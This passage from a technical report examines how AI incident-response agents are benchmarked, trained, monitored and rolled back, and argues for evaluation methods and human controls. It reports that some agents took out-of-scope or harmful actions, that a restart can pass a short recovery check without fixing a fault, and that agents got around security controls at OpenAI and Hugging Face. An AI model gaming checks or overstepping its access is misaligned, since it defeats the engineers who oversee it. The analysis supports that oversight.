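| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4%, 38.1% | 40.4%, 41.9% | 27.4%, 26.7% |

The last two columns imply that 16% to 32% of successful repairs without noise, and 26% to 36% with it, followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent matched a familiar symptom to an action that happened to work. In other cases it saw that the failure was continuing and tried other actions until it succeeded. A company that rewarded only recovery would therefore reward wrong diagnoses too, so automated scores, like engineers' ratings, should assess the diagnosis and the repair separately.

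Newer models have done much better on SREGym-Lite, a smaller version with 17 faults. Rachleff and colleagues list the best published score for each model as of October 15, 2026, counting only runs in which the agent got both the diagnosis and the repair right. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 45.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each scored 76.5%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.3%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both reached 100% in Cognition's Devin Oncall. Cognition ran those tests itself, but another company's agent, CloudThinker, also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra on the public leaderboard.

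Seventeen faults are too few to show that an agent is nearly perfect. An agent that handles 84% of similar faults would still have about a 5% chance of handling all 17. A perfect score also makes the benchmark useless for further training, because every attempt gets the same reward. SREGym's tools can produce more problems, though. They allow 3,623 combinations of a fault and a place to put it, and the existing 90 problems use only 2.5% of these.

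### Many faults at once

In SREGym, the agent deals with one problem and then stops. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) keeps it on duty for a nominal 90 minutes. About sixty faults arrive in the first hour, at an increasing rate, and about six are active at a time on average. The benchmark removes each one after four to twelve minutes. The agent runs every two minutes, with its own notes and a list of all alerts so far, and has to work out which alerts belong together. Some faults are bugs in plausible code changes that passed the service's tests, so rolling back the change is often the right repair.

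The agent can earn credit for three things on each fault:

- *a* is 1 if it links the fault's alerts to a distinct incident.
- *b* is 1 if it names the exact service and the code, setting or other item responsible.
- *c* is 1 if it repairs the fault before the benchmark removes it.

The overall score is

100 × (1 − d/2) × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc) / 3,

where *d* is 1 if the agent ever attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets, and 0 otherwise. One such attempt halves the score. A lucky repair earns nothing without a correct diagnosis, and an agent that diagnosed every fault but repaired none would score about 67.

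A separate measure, intervention risk, covers actions that could harm other parts of the system:

Risk = (out-of-scope actions + forbidden attempts) / (executed actions + forbidden attempts).

An action is out of scope if it affects services that the incident could not have reached. An agent that carried out ten actions, two of them out of scope, and attempted one forbidden operation would have a risk of 3/11, or 27%. No agent attempted a forbidden operation in the tests. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, had the highest risk, at 35%.

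Keep-agent, which groups alerts by fixed rules and calls a language model once per turn, had the best score, 41.3 out of 100. A script with no language model came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time, and only Keep-agent took any faults (three) through all three stages.

Agents also took actions that failed to repair faults. Running on Kimi K2.5, ReAct took 46 actions, 44 of them on services with an active fault that it never repaired. In another run, Claude Code found a service running a bad version, but it tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark blocked before rolling the service back. The rollback came two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, which was too late for the repair to take effect. As more faults arrived, agents filed many more incident reports but made few extra repairs.

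The same ReAct agent repaired half the faults in runs with five faults, 18% in runs with ten, and 0.6% in the full test. The agent also had longer to repair each fault in the shorter runs, among other differences, so the number of faults may not explain the whole drop.

These scores are a poor guide to the best current agents. Tian and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna to keep costs down, and acknowledge that neither was the most capable model. Nobody appears to have published SRE-Marathon results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The test is also deliberately harsher than a normal hour of operations. Small differences between agents mean little, because ReAct scored anywhere from 7.3 to 20.1 on the same application depending on which faults occurred.

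### Common mistakes in automated diagnosis

A training reward has to discourage the mistakes that agents make on these benchmarks. The most common mistake in SREGym was settling on the first abnormal thing the agent found. In one problem, an online shop's front end was missing a setting, but neither Stratus nor Claude Code looked at it in any run. Stratus blamed a low memory limit on another service, and Claude Code blamed the tracing software. In another, someone had set an invalid database password. One agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but still concluded that the service was short of memory.

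Agents also looked for causes in the application when the fault was in the hardware. For example, no agent suggested checking a disk that was returning intermittent read errors. The models tested are now out of date, but Rachleff and colleagues still see agents stop too early in production systems.

*Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines 640 attempts by a small model, Qwen3-4B, to diagnose 80 incidents in a banking system. The model always considered several possible causes and how the failure might have spread, but in 68% of attempts its final answer did not match its own analysis of that spread. In 76% of attempts, it justified its answer by citing a large anomaly score, which measures how far a signal is from its recent average.

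Large anomalies were a poor clue to which component was at fault. A memory metric on one server counted as abnormal in 97% of the periods with no fault, because routine memory cleanup made it rise and fall every five minutes. The faulty component had the largest anomaly score in only 8% of incidents. An engineer who skims a report like this may see sound analysis and approve a conclusion that doesn't follow from it.

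Lee and colleagues also showed the model a correctly solved example with a different root cause. The model copied the example's cause in 44% of its answers, and its share of correct first answers fell from 16% to 9%. Accurate lessons from stored incidents might similarly mislead an agent that uses a small model, though larger models may be less susceptible.

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran six models through 48,000 simulated failure scenarios, sorted their mistakes into 16 types, and examined which mistakes predict a wrong final answer. A company could use such a list to give an agent feedback on its reasoning as well as its conclusion.

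### Training on evidence from test systems

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) describes an AI agent with separate parts for planning, reading the system and changing it. The team trained only the planner, a 14-billion-parameter model. They took Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions to 23 tasks on AIOpsLab, an older benchmark of live faults, removed the wasted steps and used the result as training data.

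At each step of an investigation, the planner proposed four possible next moves. A language model gave most of each move's reward, R, between 0 and 1. Sixty percent of the reward depended on whether the reasoning followed from the evidence and whether the move targeted the right part of the system. The rest covered the choice of action, the summary of earlier findings, the stated confidence and the format. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared each move with the other three:

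advantage = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training made moves with a positive advantage more likely. Yang and colleagues tested the planner on 63 other tasks, 48 of which involved types of fault absent from its training.

| | Detecting a fault | Locating it | Finding the root cause | Repairing it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 22 | 22 | 12 | 7 | 63 |
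| Before training | 65.5% | 22.7% | 6.7% | 14.3% | 33.7% |
| After training | 90.9% | 18.2% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 42.9% |

The agent improved mostly at noticing that something was wrong. It got slightly worse at locating faults, which the paper attributes to too much exploration in one passage and too little in another. Repairs didn't improve, which is unsurprising because a separate, untrained part of the agent carried them out.

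The trained agent solved 27 of the 63 tasks in a single run, compared with 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues present this as a small model beating a much larger one, but the comparison is biased against Sonnet because the test excluded 23 tasks that Sonnet had solved and included all 37 that it had failed. Sonnet solved 57% of the full benchmark.

The team also reused those 37 failed investigations. A second model read each one alongside a successful investigation of a similar fault and wrote a corrected plan for the agent to follow. These plans raised the untrained agent's average success rate from 24.9% to 29.7% but barely changed the trained agent's, which went from 33.5% to 33.8%. The team used only successful investigations for training, so the failures didn't change any model's weights.

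Lee and colleagues trained their small model more directly on known faults. They stopped an investigation partway through and had the model finish it 16 times. If the model named the right cause in some endings and a wrong one in others, training made the right endings more likely. If all the endings were wrong, the researchers gave the model hints to help it get a right answer, then removed the hints before training. Another language model rejected endings in which the model got the right answer by misreading the evidence, which should stop it from learning from lucky guesses.

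This system got everything right in 48.7% of the banking incidents, compared with 18.5% for OpsAgent, a trained model more than three times its size. Some of the gain came from better input, which also included how often each signal looked abnormal when nothing was wrong.

Both projects trained agents without ratings from on-call engineers, but neither rewarded the agent for making a service recover. AOI's reward came mostly from a language model's scores for each step, and Lee and colleagues rewarded correct diagnoses of recorded incidents, which involved no repair. The two projects show that training on injected faults can improve diagnosis, but its effect on repairs is largely untested.

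According to Clark and colleagues, Datadog released Scout 1.0, a model specialized for SRE, in October 2026 and reported its SREGym results. Datadog evidently doesn't share Rachleff and colleagues' view that better general models have made specialized training unnecessary.

### How a bad repair can pass a recovery check

An agent trained on recovery will learn to satisfy whatever the check measures. On ITBench, another benchmark of live faults, a script that only restarted services could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems, because the restarts cleared the alerts. In both ITBench and AIOpsLab, an agent could also find the program causing the fault and switch it off. SREGym hides that program and checks the state of the system instead of its alerts.

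The length of the check matters too. SRE-Marathon counts a repair only if the symptom does not return before the benchmark removes the fault, which rules out fixes that fail within minutes. But no fault lasts more than twelve minutes, so restarting a service could count as a repair even if a leak would bring the symptom back two hours later.

Suppose a restart always passes a twenty-minute check, while an agent that looks for the leak fixes it 80% of the time. The average reward is 1 for restarting and 0.8 for investigating, so training will favor restarts. With a three-hour check, the restart earns nothing. Agents may already lean towards restarts, which accounted for 29–40% of the changes that Claude Code and Codex made on SREGym.

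Longer checks make training slower. If an agent makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 faults, a three-hour check after each attempt would take 24,000 hours of test-system time in total. Developers can speed up training by running many copies of the system at once and making test leaks grow faster. They can also check directly whether the defect is still there, as SREGym does. In production nobody knows the defect in advance, so an agent that learns from real incidents needs the longer checks.

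Simply penalizing restarts would be a mistake, because some failures require one. In one SREGym problem, services give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. A brief shortage of computing power causes so many retries that the system stays overloaded after the shortage has passed. According to SREGym, the full repair for such failures is to remove the underlying resource limit and restart the application to clear the backlog.

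A repair can also restore one service and harm others. SRE-Marathon measures this by counting failed and slow user requests and comparing the total with that of a run in which nobody intervened. With one agent, RAG with Kimi K2.5, the total was about 50% higher than with no intervention. Yet the agent's intervention risk was only 1.5%, meaning that nearly all of its actions were on services that the incident could have affected. Limiting an agent to those services therefore doesn't guarantee that its actions are safe. The request count also wouldn't reveal deleted data that no user requested during the test, or a security setting that the agent had weakened.

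Tests cover only the faults that someone thought to include. Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right on 60.8% of the SREGym problems taken from older benchmarks, but on only 28.2% of those with new kinds of failure. An agent trained on a fixed set of faults could do similarly badly on faults outside that set. Test systems are also much smaller than real ones. SREGym's largest application has 40 services, while large technology companies run thousands.

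Companies can fill some of these gaps with their own past incidents, which include failures that no test designer would have imagined. Datadog tests its agent on cases that pair a known root cause with a snapshot of the data available at the time. But the snapshot doesn't change when the agent attempts a repair, so these cases can test only its diagnosis. Someone still has to establish the true cause of each incident.

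### Questions that still need people

Recovery checks don't establish which problem to fix first. SRE-Marathon's measure of harm to users weights every request equally, so a failed payment counts the same as a failed attempt to view a product. One SREGym problem combines a fault that blocks users with one that affects only a monitoring tool, and the designers expect the agent to prioritize the fault that blocks users. That priority is usually right, but a company investigating a security breach might need its monitoring back first.

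People have to decide which services to restore first, how much data loss is acceptable and which repairs are too disruptive to automate, but they can do this during working hours. Developers can then build those decisions into the reward or into limits on what the agent may do. Unexpected trade-offs will still need someone on call.

Some of what experienced engineers know can also come from data. Lee and colleagues' record of normal behavior can show that a graph always looks a certain way, which an experienced colleague might otherwise have to point out. It wouldn't include a sale planned for tomorrow, or an important customer's half-finished move to a new system.

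| Question | Where the answer should come from |
|---|---|
| Did the agent's command run? | The command's log |
| Did the service recover and stay healthy? | Automated checks that last long enough for the fault to return |
| Did the agent find the cause of an injected fault? | The record of what the test system changed |
| Did the agent find the cause of a real incident? | An engineer with time to investigate, on an audited sample |
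| Is this signal unusual for this service? | Past data, corrected by engineers who know of exceptions |
| Was the repair worth the disruption? | The people responsible for the service, in advance where possible |
| Was the report clear and useful? | The on-call engineer, preferably the next day |

Only the last of these questions depends mainly on the opinion of the engineer who was on call. Even so, some products treat an engineer's approval as enough to learn from. Datadog advertises a preview of an infrastructure agent that learns "from every approved change" so that it can do more without help. It would be safer to treat approval only as permission to act, and to learn from the change only after the service has stayed healthy for long enough that the fault should have returned if the repair had failed.

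## Undoing what an agent did and what it learned

When a recovery check runs for hours, a team may not find out that a repair failed until long after the agent made it. By then the team may have to undo both the change to the system and the lesson the agent stored because the change seemed to work. Reversing the change usually doesn't remove the lesson.

### Repairs that must leave the system no worse

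*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the incident-response system that later ran on SREGym. The system is built around undo and has four agents: one detects failures, one diagnoses them, one repairs them and one undoes repairs that don't help. The detection and diagnosis agents can read the system they monitor but not change it.

Stratus has to meet a safety condition that Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression: a failed repair must leave the system no worse than before. To apply it, Stratus needs a number for how bad things are. The paper defines severity as

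μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the weights are positive and a total outage counts as infinite. Before each repair, the repair agent records the system's state and severity. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If the number is the same or lower, the repair stays. If it is higher, the undo agent restores the recorded state. Severity between attempts can therefore never rise above its starting level.

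Severity can rise during an attempt, though. In one of the paper's illustrations, an upgrade shuts down a service's servers, which raises severity from 15 to 22, then restarts them with a new version, which lowers it to 11. With a faulty version, severity would reach 30, and users would be affected before the undo agent brought it back to 15.

The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time, with no changes by anyone else. During an incident, though, several engineers may be working on the same service. The condition also covers only harm that the severity formula measures. Restarting the leaking login service stops the alerts, so the restart is not undone even though it doesn't fix the leak. A repair that corrupts data without setting off an alert also won't trigger the undo.

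### How Stratus restricts and reverses commands

Stratus allows a change only if it has a matching undo. It blocks commands such as deleting a namespace (a whole section of a Kubernetes system). A similar rule would presumably have stopped the Cost Explorer deletion. Stratus makes some other commands reversible. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, Stratus moves it to a backup disk instead. The agent must also issue one simple command at a time, because no checker could cover every combination. Where Kubernetes supports it, Stratus simulates a command before running it.

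Some of these rules simply keep the agent from hanging, for example in an interactive session it cannot use. Without them, 10.5% of the commands from the GPT-4o version would have caused this.

Each time the agent changes something, Stratus adds the command and the affected object's earlier state to a list. The undo agent reverses the changes on this list, newest first. Kubernetes makes this fairly easy because engineers describe the state they want and Kubernetes works towards it, so Stratus can undo a change by resubmitting the old description. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restoring data inside applications and reversing effects on outside systems may need more than this.

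### One repair, reversed and retried

The paper describes Stratus working on a hotel-booking application that someone has redeployed without its storage classes, the settings that specify what kind of disk Kubernetes gives each database. The databases can't start, so most of the application fails.

The agent first suspected Consul, the directory that the application's services use to find one another, because a log showed a refused connection. It reported that it had finished, but all 117 requests sent by the check failed. The agent then found a database waiting for a storage class that didn't exist. It created one, but set it up for disks from Amazon's cloud, which the test system couldn't supply, so the application stayed broken.

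The undo agent then deleted the new storage class. Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to the disk supplier of an existing storage class, so leaving the mistake in place would have blocked the correct repair.

On the second attempt, the agent listed the available storage classes, saw that all six the application needed were missing, and created them with a supplier that the test system did have. Several services were still crashing when it finished, so an immediate check would have marked a correct repair as failed. The check waited five minutes, and this time all 117 requests succeeded.

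The undo didn't cover the agent's notes. After a failed attempt, Stratus writes a reflection and passes it to the next attempt. Here the reflection contained the useful finding about storage but also the theory about Consul, so the agent restarted Consul in its second attempt, although Consul had been running normally all along.

### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested three versions of Stratus, all using GPT-4o, on the repair problems in two benchmarks.

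| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 69.2% | 50% |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 50% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying from where the last attempt ended solved only one more problem than a single attempt. Adding undo solved six more. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs left the system in a worse state, which made the next repair harder. On ITBench, undo made no difference, because restarts were enough to clear the alerts in eight of the nine problems Stratus solved.

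Thirteen problems is a small sample, and GPT-4o is long out of date. With the newer Sonnet 4.6 and no noise, Stratus had the highest repair rate of any agent on SREGym, and Clark and colleagues attribute this to undo and retry. With noise, its rate fell by 17 points, while Claude Code's barely changed. This may be because an unrelated disturbance between the two severity readings could make a good repair look harmful and trigger an undo, though nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

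Undo also lets an agent keep guessing safely. On SREGym without noise, Stratus averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. Repeated guessing is a reasonable way to restore service, but a repair that works on the fourth guess is weak evidence about the cause, so the agent shouldn't store it as an explanation.

All of this evidence comes from test systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, classes Stratus as benchmark evidence and notes that every report from production comes from the company that built the agent. DualLane, one of these production agents, still had an agent-induced error rate of 7.1% after more than a year.

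Commercial products offer some forms of undo. AWS says that its incident-response agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for reversing it, and runs nothing until someone approves. An engineer who approves a change in a hurry therefore still has written steps for reversing it. Takayama reports in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* that AWS first gave the agent permission to make changes in August 2026, and that the customer sets an upper limit on what it can do.

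### What undo can't reach

*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) cites a scheme for grading an agent's actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. An idempotent action, such as setting a memory limit to two gigabytes, has the same effect however often it is repeated. A reversible action has an exact undo. A compensable action needs a new action, such as a refund, to make up for it. Deleting the only copy of a customer's records is irreversible.

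An agent's effects outside the company are usually the hard ones to undo. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) lists sent emails, posted messages and moved money among the changes that can be corrected but not reversed, and advises teams to write the correcting code before they need it. IT Brew's *how reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) describes a Rubrik product that restores files, databases and settings from snapshots after an agent's mistake. But Rubrik's head of AI warns that bank transfers and other actions beyond the customer's control are harder to undo.

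A traffic shift can be just as hard to undo. Suppose the agent moves traffic from a failing data center to its neighbor, which then becomes overloaded. Moving the traffic back restores the routing but doesn't recover the requests that failed in the meantime, and repeated retries may keep the neighbor overloaded. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that taking a group of machines out of service may be low-risk at most times but high-risk during a regional peak.

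They also warn that when AI tools help developers submit dozens of changes in quick succession, rolling back to the last good version may remove bug fixes and security patches made since then. Google's answer is to rely more on feature flags, switches that turn off one piece of code and leave the rest running.

### Limiting the damage beforehand

Because undo has these gaps, companies also limit how far a bad change can spread by using staged releases, which reach a few machines or users first. According to paddo, Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week to reach everywhere, while Vercel, a web-hosting company, moves through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users at six hours a stage. Six hours would be long enough for the login service's leak to return, but the billing service's leak takes nine hours. An agent in the middle of an outage can't wait a week, but it can often try a repair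 on one server before applying it to the rest.

Google limits how fast its agents can act and requires their tools to support a dry run, which predicts a change's effects without making it. A separate system carries out the changes and checks that each one concerns an open incident and doesn't conflict with another action in progress. If the risk looks high, the system withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and asks an engineer to decide. This is sensible, but it sends the riskiest decisions to people who may already be handling the same outage.

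The same system includes a "Red Button", Google's name for a control that lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or stop all agents from acting without approval. The control sits outside the agent, so it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. As paddo points out, a stop switch has to exist before an outage, because adding one during the outage requires the kind of release the team is trying to avoid.

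Small teams can build simpler versions. *My pipeline inspector got hands* (Seifert, 2026) describes an agent that fixes failed data-processing jobs. It edits the code, deploys it, reruns the job and reverses the edit if the job fails again. It logs every attempt and makes at most three on the same job within 24 hours. Its off switch is a table in which a missing entry counts as "on", so accidentally deleting the entry would reactivate a disabled agent. Treating a missing entry as "off" would be safer for a system that changes live code.

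None of these protections replaces a backup kept where the agent can't delete it. The backup also has to be recent, because restoring last night's copy of a database loses everything customers have done today.

### Versions of a lesson and records of its source

The undo tools described so far act on production systems, but the agent's lessons are stored elsewhere. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that can return an agent's entire long-term memory to an earlier state, but doesn't try to undo what the agent did elsewhere. A team that wants to do both has to connect the two kinds of tools. A simple start would be to flag any lesson that came from a repair when someone reverses it. The team may prefer to rewrite such a lesson instead of deleting it, since "this repair failed here" is worth remembering.

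Versioned memory is already commercially available. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes an agent-building service that saves a read-only copy of a memory each time it changes. Developers can restore a memory to an earlier version and label each version with its source. The copies expire after a year by default, but they last only 48 hours after someone deletes the memory itself, so a team that deletes a lesson on Friday evening could not recover it on Monday.

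Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar service that logs which agent and session each memory came from. Both services are for agents in general, so they don't automatically record what an operations team would most want to know: the incident, the engineer, and whether they had just woken up. A team could add these as labels in Google Cloud's service.

Returning a single memory to an earlier version keeps everything else the agent has learned, including any later lessons that built on the bad version. ChronoMem takes a snapshot of the whole memory at every change, so restoring an earlier snapshot removes those lessons, along with all the good ones learned since. Su and colleagues tested it on long conversations, not on incidents.

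To remove only the affected lessons, a team has to know how the agent used the bad one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' behavior, proposes storing each memory with the evidence behind it and whether later observations have replaced it. Each time an agent retrieves a memory, the system would also record which conclusions, actions and new memories followed. No incident-response product's documentation appears to describe a record this complete.

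### Testing a lesson before the agent relies on it

A holding period would keep an agent from using a new lesson until the fault has had time to recur. No maker of incident-response agents appears to document one. The nearest example that paddo gives is from Anthropic. After three changes caused weeks of complaints about Claude Code's quality, the company promised "soak periods" and gradual release for some changes to it.

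The right length depends on the fault. One day would be plenty for the login service, but catching most recurring incidents would take about three weeks. Some lessons are needed immediately, for example when a supplier's system is down. A team could let the agent use such a lesson at once, but mark it as unconfirmed and give it an expiry date.

AWS does something similar. It builds "learned skills" partly from engineers' verdicts on whether findings were accurate, according to AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*. AWS's *Learned Skills* says that when the agent has access to the live system, it tests each pattern before storing it, leaves out any it disproves, and describes unconfirmed ones cautiously. The examples are mostly about how to investigate, such as avoiding a query that always fails. An agent can test a query in seconds, but it has to wait to find out whether a repair lasts.

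Google replays past incidents in nightly tests that help decide whether a new version of its agent is ready for release. The tests require an exact match on the repair, so an answer of "roll back" fails unless it names the right program and version. Nobody appears to document doing this for each new lesson, though it would be straightforward to run the agent on past login incidents with and without the lesson. Someone other than the lesson's author would need to have verified the causes of those incidents.

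### Returning to earlier weights

Once training on bad examples has changed a model's weights, the team has to restore an earlier model or retrain without those examples. OpenAI took about a day to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update made it sycophantic, but no company appears to have published an account of doing this with an incident-response agent.

Restoring the old model is quick if the company kept a copy, along with the prompts and tools that worked with it, but this discards everything useful the model learned afterwards. Retraining keeps more of what it learned but takes longer, and the team must know which examples to remove. Teams therefore need to record which feedback went into each version.

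Staged release helps less here than with ordinary software. As paddo argues about AI products, showing a new version to 5% of users for six hours reveals little if the problem surfaces only in complaints three weeks later. An incident-response agent also handles far fewer incidents than a website gets visits, so a small share of its work might include none that would reveal the problem.

### A wrong lesson from Monday to Friday

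In this invented example, the login service is still leaking memory. Early on Monday, a tired engineer writes, "Login failures come from extra traffic. Add servers first," and the agent stores it. New servers start with free memory, so adding them gets logins working again for a few hours, and the lesson seems right. By the time a colleague finds the leak on Friday, the agent has read the lesson in twelve incidents.

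The colleague disables the lesson and stops the agent from changing the login service, which prevents a thirteenth case. The colleague then has to find the existing twelve. If the memory store logs every retrieval, a quick search will find them. Otherwise, someone has to reread every investigation since Monday, or about 33 at the rate Kiro's agent works.

| What the agent did | Incidents | What the team has to do |
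|---|---|---|
| Checked the traffic and rejected the lesson | 4 | Reverse nothing, and keep the records as evidence |
| Added login servers | 5 | Remove the servers once the leak is fixed |
| Limited logins from a partner's app | 2 | Lift the limits and tell the partner about the refused logins |
| Posted a public message blaming heavy traffic | 1 | Publish a correction |

The order matters because removing the extra servers before fixing the leak would send more traffic to the remaining ones, which might then fail sooner. The team also can't simply restore Monday's settings. If another engineer added servers on Wednesday for a Saturday sale, restoring everything would remove those too.

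*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each agent task an identifier that every system records with each change the task makes. A team could then reverse one task's changes without affecting other people's work, restoring saved versions where they exist and taking corrective actions where they don't. The paper leaves open how much of a long task to reverse, and when the agent should repair a half-finished change instead.

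The lesson has also spread beyond Monday's note. The agent acted on it in eight incidents, and the summary of each records an apparent success. On Wednesday the agent turned the repeated repair into a playbook, and on Thursday an automatic export copied six of the engineers' approvals into a training set. The team therefore has sixteen items to correct or delete: the note, eight summaries, one playbook and six training examples. If the team deletes only the note, the agent can relearn the lesson from the summaries.

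Restoring the agent's whole memory to Sunday's version would remove the note, the summaries and the playbook at once. It would also remove the week's good lessons and the four cases in which the agent had correctly rejected the bad lesson, and it would leave the training set unchanged. If a new model has already learned from that set, the team also has to restore the previous weights.

The team can then replay the twelve incidents from saved telemetry. If the agent still attributes them to traffic, a copy of the lesson probably remains somewhere. If the agent finds the leak, the team can let it make changes to the login service again, starting with ones an engineer can easily reverse.

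## The dispute over making agents the first responders

Audits, corrections and clean-ups take time from engineers who have little to spare. Some people in the industry therefore want the agent to answer alerts and call a person only for problems it can't solve. Engineers would get fewer pages, sleep more and have more time to check the problems that reached them. Critics expect this to make the worst outages harder to handle and to leave engineers less able to judge the agent's work.

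### The case for agents answering first

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that teams designed their alert thresholds, dashboards and rotations to ration human attention. To avoid waking engineers too often, teams set thresholds high and ignore weak signals, such as a gradual 3% rise in response times. An agent can investigate these signals with little effort. Tane proposes that it run thousands of checks, close false alarms with its reasoning attached, and test several explanations of each real problem at once. It would then either repair the fault or page an engineer with the evidence assembled. It would also check every code change for possible harm to production before anyone merged it.

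Tane thinks the need is growing because agents now write most of the code, and teams can release it only as fast as people can work out what broke. *Claude on call*, Anthropic's account of an agent that responds first when automated tests and releases fail, reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If incidents grow anywhere near as fast, human on-call engineers will be overloaded however well the company designs its rating forms.

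Tane suggests that teams start with a two-week trial. Teams would pick their noisiest alert, give an agent read access to the telemetry, and have it post its conclusion before any engineer looks at the alert. They would then count how often an engineer reached a conclusion the agent hadn't.

The trial is safe and easy to run, but it would make almost any agent look good. If 98% of the noisy alert's firings are false alarms, an agent that always answered "false alarm" would be right 98% of the time. Engineers who already dismiss the alert without reading it would have no reason to disagree, and they would see the agent's answer before forming their own. A fairer trial would include an alert that is often real and have engineers write down their conclusion before seeing the agent's.

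### What early users report

Cognition sells Devin Oncall, an incident-response agent that several companies already use as a first responder. The table shows its customers' results, taken from Rachleff and colleagues and from Cognition's *How Modal uses Devin to investigate 80% of its incidents*, alongside Anthropic's account of its own team.

| Team | What the agent does | What people still do | Reported result |
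|---|---|---|---|
| Reducto | Handles most engineering alerts first and often repairs medium-severity problems | Review code changes that the agent has tested | Engineers mostly don't get paged any more |
| AngelList | Investigates incidents and resolves some alone | Repair the rest | The agent handled 50% of incidents from start to finish |
| Modal | Investigates alerts before anyone opens the thread | Read each investigation to see whether it holds up | Useful findings in about 80% of incidents |
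| Anthropic's testing and release team | Decides which alerts can wait until morning, and investigates incidents | Review, merge and deploy fixes | First analysis after a median of 14 minutes |

At Reducto, Devin also detected a worrying trend across several alerts and opened an incident well before the company's own production alerts fired. This is the kind of weak signal that Tane says people can't spare the time to watch.

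All of these results come from companies with something to sell, and none of them measures whether repaired faults stayed repaired. An incident "handled end-to-end" could be one where the agent restarted the login service and the fault returned two hours later. Rachleff and colleagues also say that Devin correctly identified the root causes of AngelList's incidents 3.5 times as often as the company's previous agent. They don't give the earlier agent's accuracy, so the rise could be from 10% to 35% or from 25% to nearly 90%.

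Some versions of the proposal don't reduce night-time pages much. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), Nawaz Dhandala, chief executive of the monitoring company OneUptime, says he would put an agent on call today, though he wouldn't have six months earlier. His agent would investigate a failure and write a fix while the engineer slept, then wake the engineer to review and merge it, because Dhandala wants a person to approve changes to production. The engineer would sleep a little longer but still have to judge a code change just after waking. OneUptime's 22 engineers don't review every line their agents write, so the change may be to code that nobody on the team has read.

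Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that NeuBird AI's newest product makes its agent the incident commander, who directs the response and is normally a senior engineer, and that the agent brings in people when it needs their judgement. The report is based on an interview with a NeuBird executive and gives no results from incidents the agent has commanded.

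### Knowing when to call for help

Tane's plan depends on the agent recognizing a problem it can't solve. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, agrees that agents will repair many faults, but worries about an incident in which the agent makes the outage worse with one repair and then keeps trying others. The people who step in would have to understand both the original fault, which was too hard for the agent, and everything the agent has changed. They may even have to counteract the agent while it keeps making changes.

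Hochstein's argument draws on control theory. A controller that has to handle many states must be complex, which is why an agent can deal with failures that a simple script can't. But complexity also makes the controller's behavior harder for people to predict, and Hochstein believes that unexpected behavior in complex control systems contributes to the worst failures, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. He also points to recent security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents pursued their goals by getting around security controls in ways no reasonable colleague would. He expects more capable models to be harder to predict.

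Hochstein's claim is a forecast, and he doesn't count such incidents. People also make outages worse, and an undo system or a stop switch outside the agent would limit the damage. But part of the risk is lost time, which these controls can't recover. If an agent spends ten minutes on each repair and five minutes checking it, three failed repairs take 45 minutes, and no engineer may know until then. For a service that promises to be available 99.99% of the time, that is most of a year's permitted downtime. A company could instead page an engineer after the first failed repair, or after ten minutes of serious disruption, even if the agent reports progress.

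A wrong diagnosis that seems to work is harder to catch with such a rule. If the agent restarts the leaking login service and the alert clears, it has no reason to call anyone, and it could repeat the restart twelve times a day. A simple counter outside the agent could open a ticket whenever the same repair happens twice in a day, and an engineer could handle it in the morning.

### Read-only access

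In *My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool* (Salter, 2026), Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs takes a more cautious view and favors read-only access for agents during incidents. She considered an exception for trivial cases but decided against it, because any permission powerful enough to be useful is probably dangerous too. She says incidents are confusing enough without having to undo "a bizarre decision that was implemented at AI speed".

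Long would use an agent with read-only access to help responders understand the system's behavior and to tell the incident commander whom to call and who has worked long enough to need a break. Spotting tired responders could improve both the repair and the feedback they give afterward.

A read-only agent could also remove many pages. If a team gets ten alerts a day and three are real, an agent that correctly dismissed the seven false alarms would cut pages by 70% without changing anything in production. Tane's trial is therefore compatible with Long's rule, and what Tane and Long really disagree about is the three real alerts.

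But if the agent dismissed 5% of the real alerts, the team would miss four or five problems a month. Nobody would see those mistakes to correct them, as with the vaccine reminders that SmartCDS hid.

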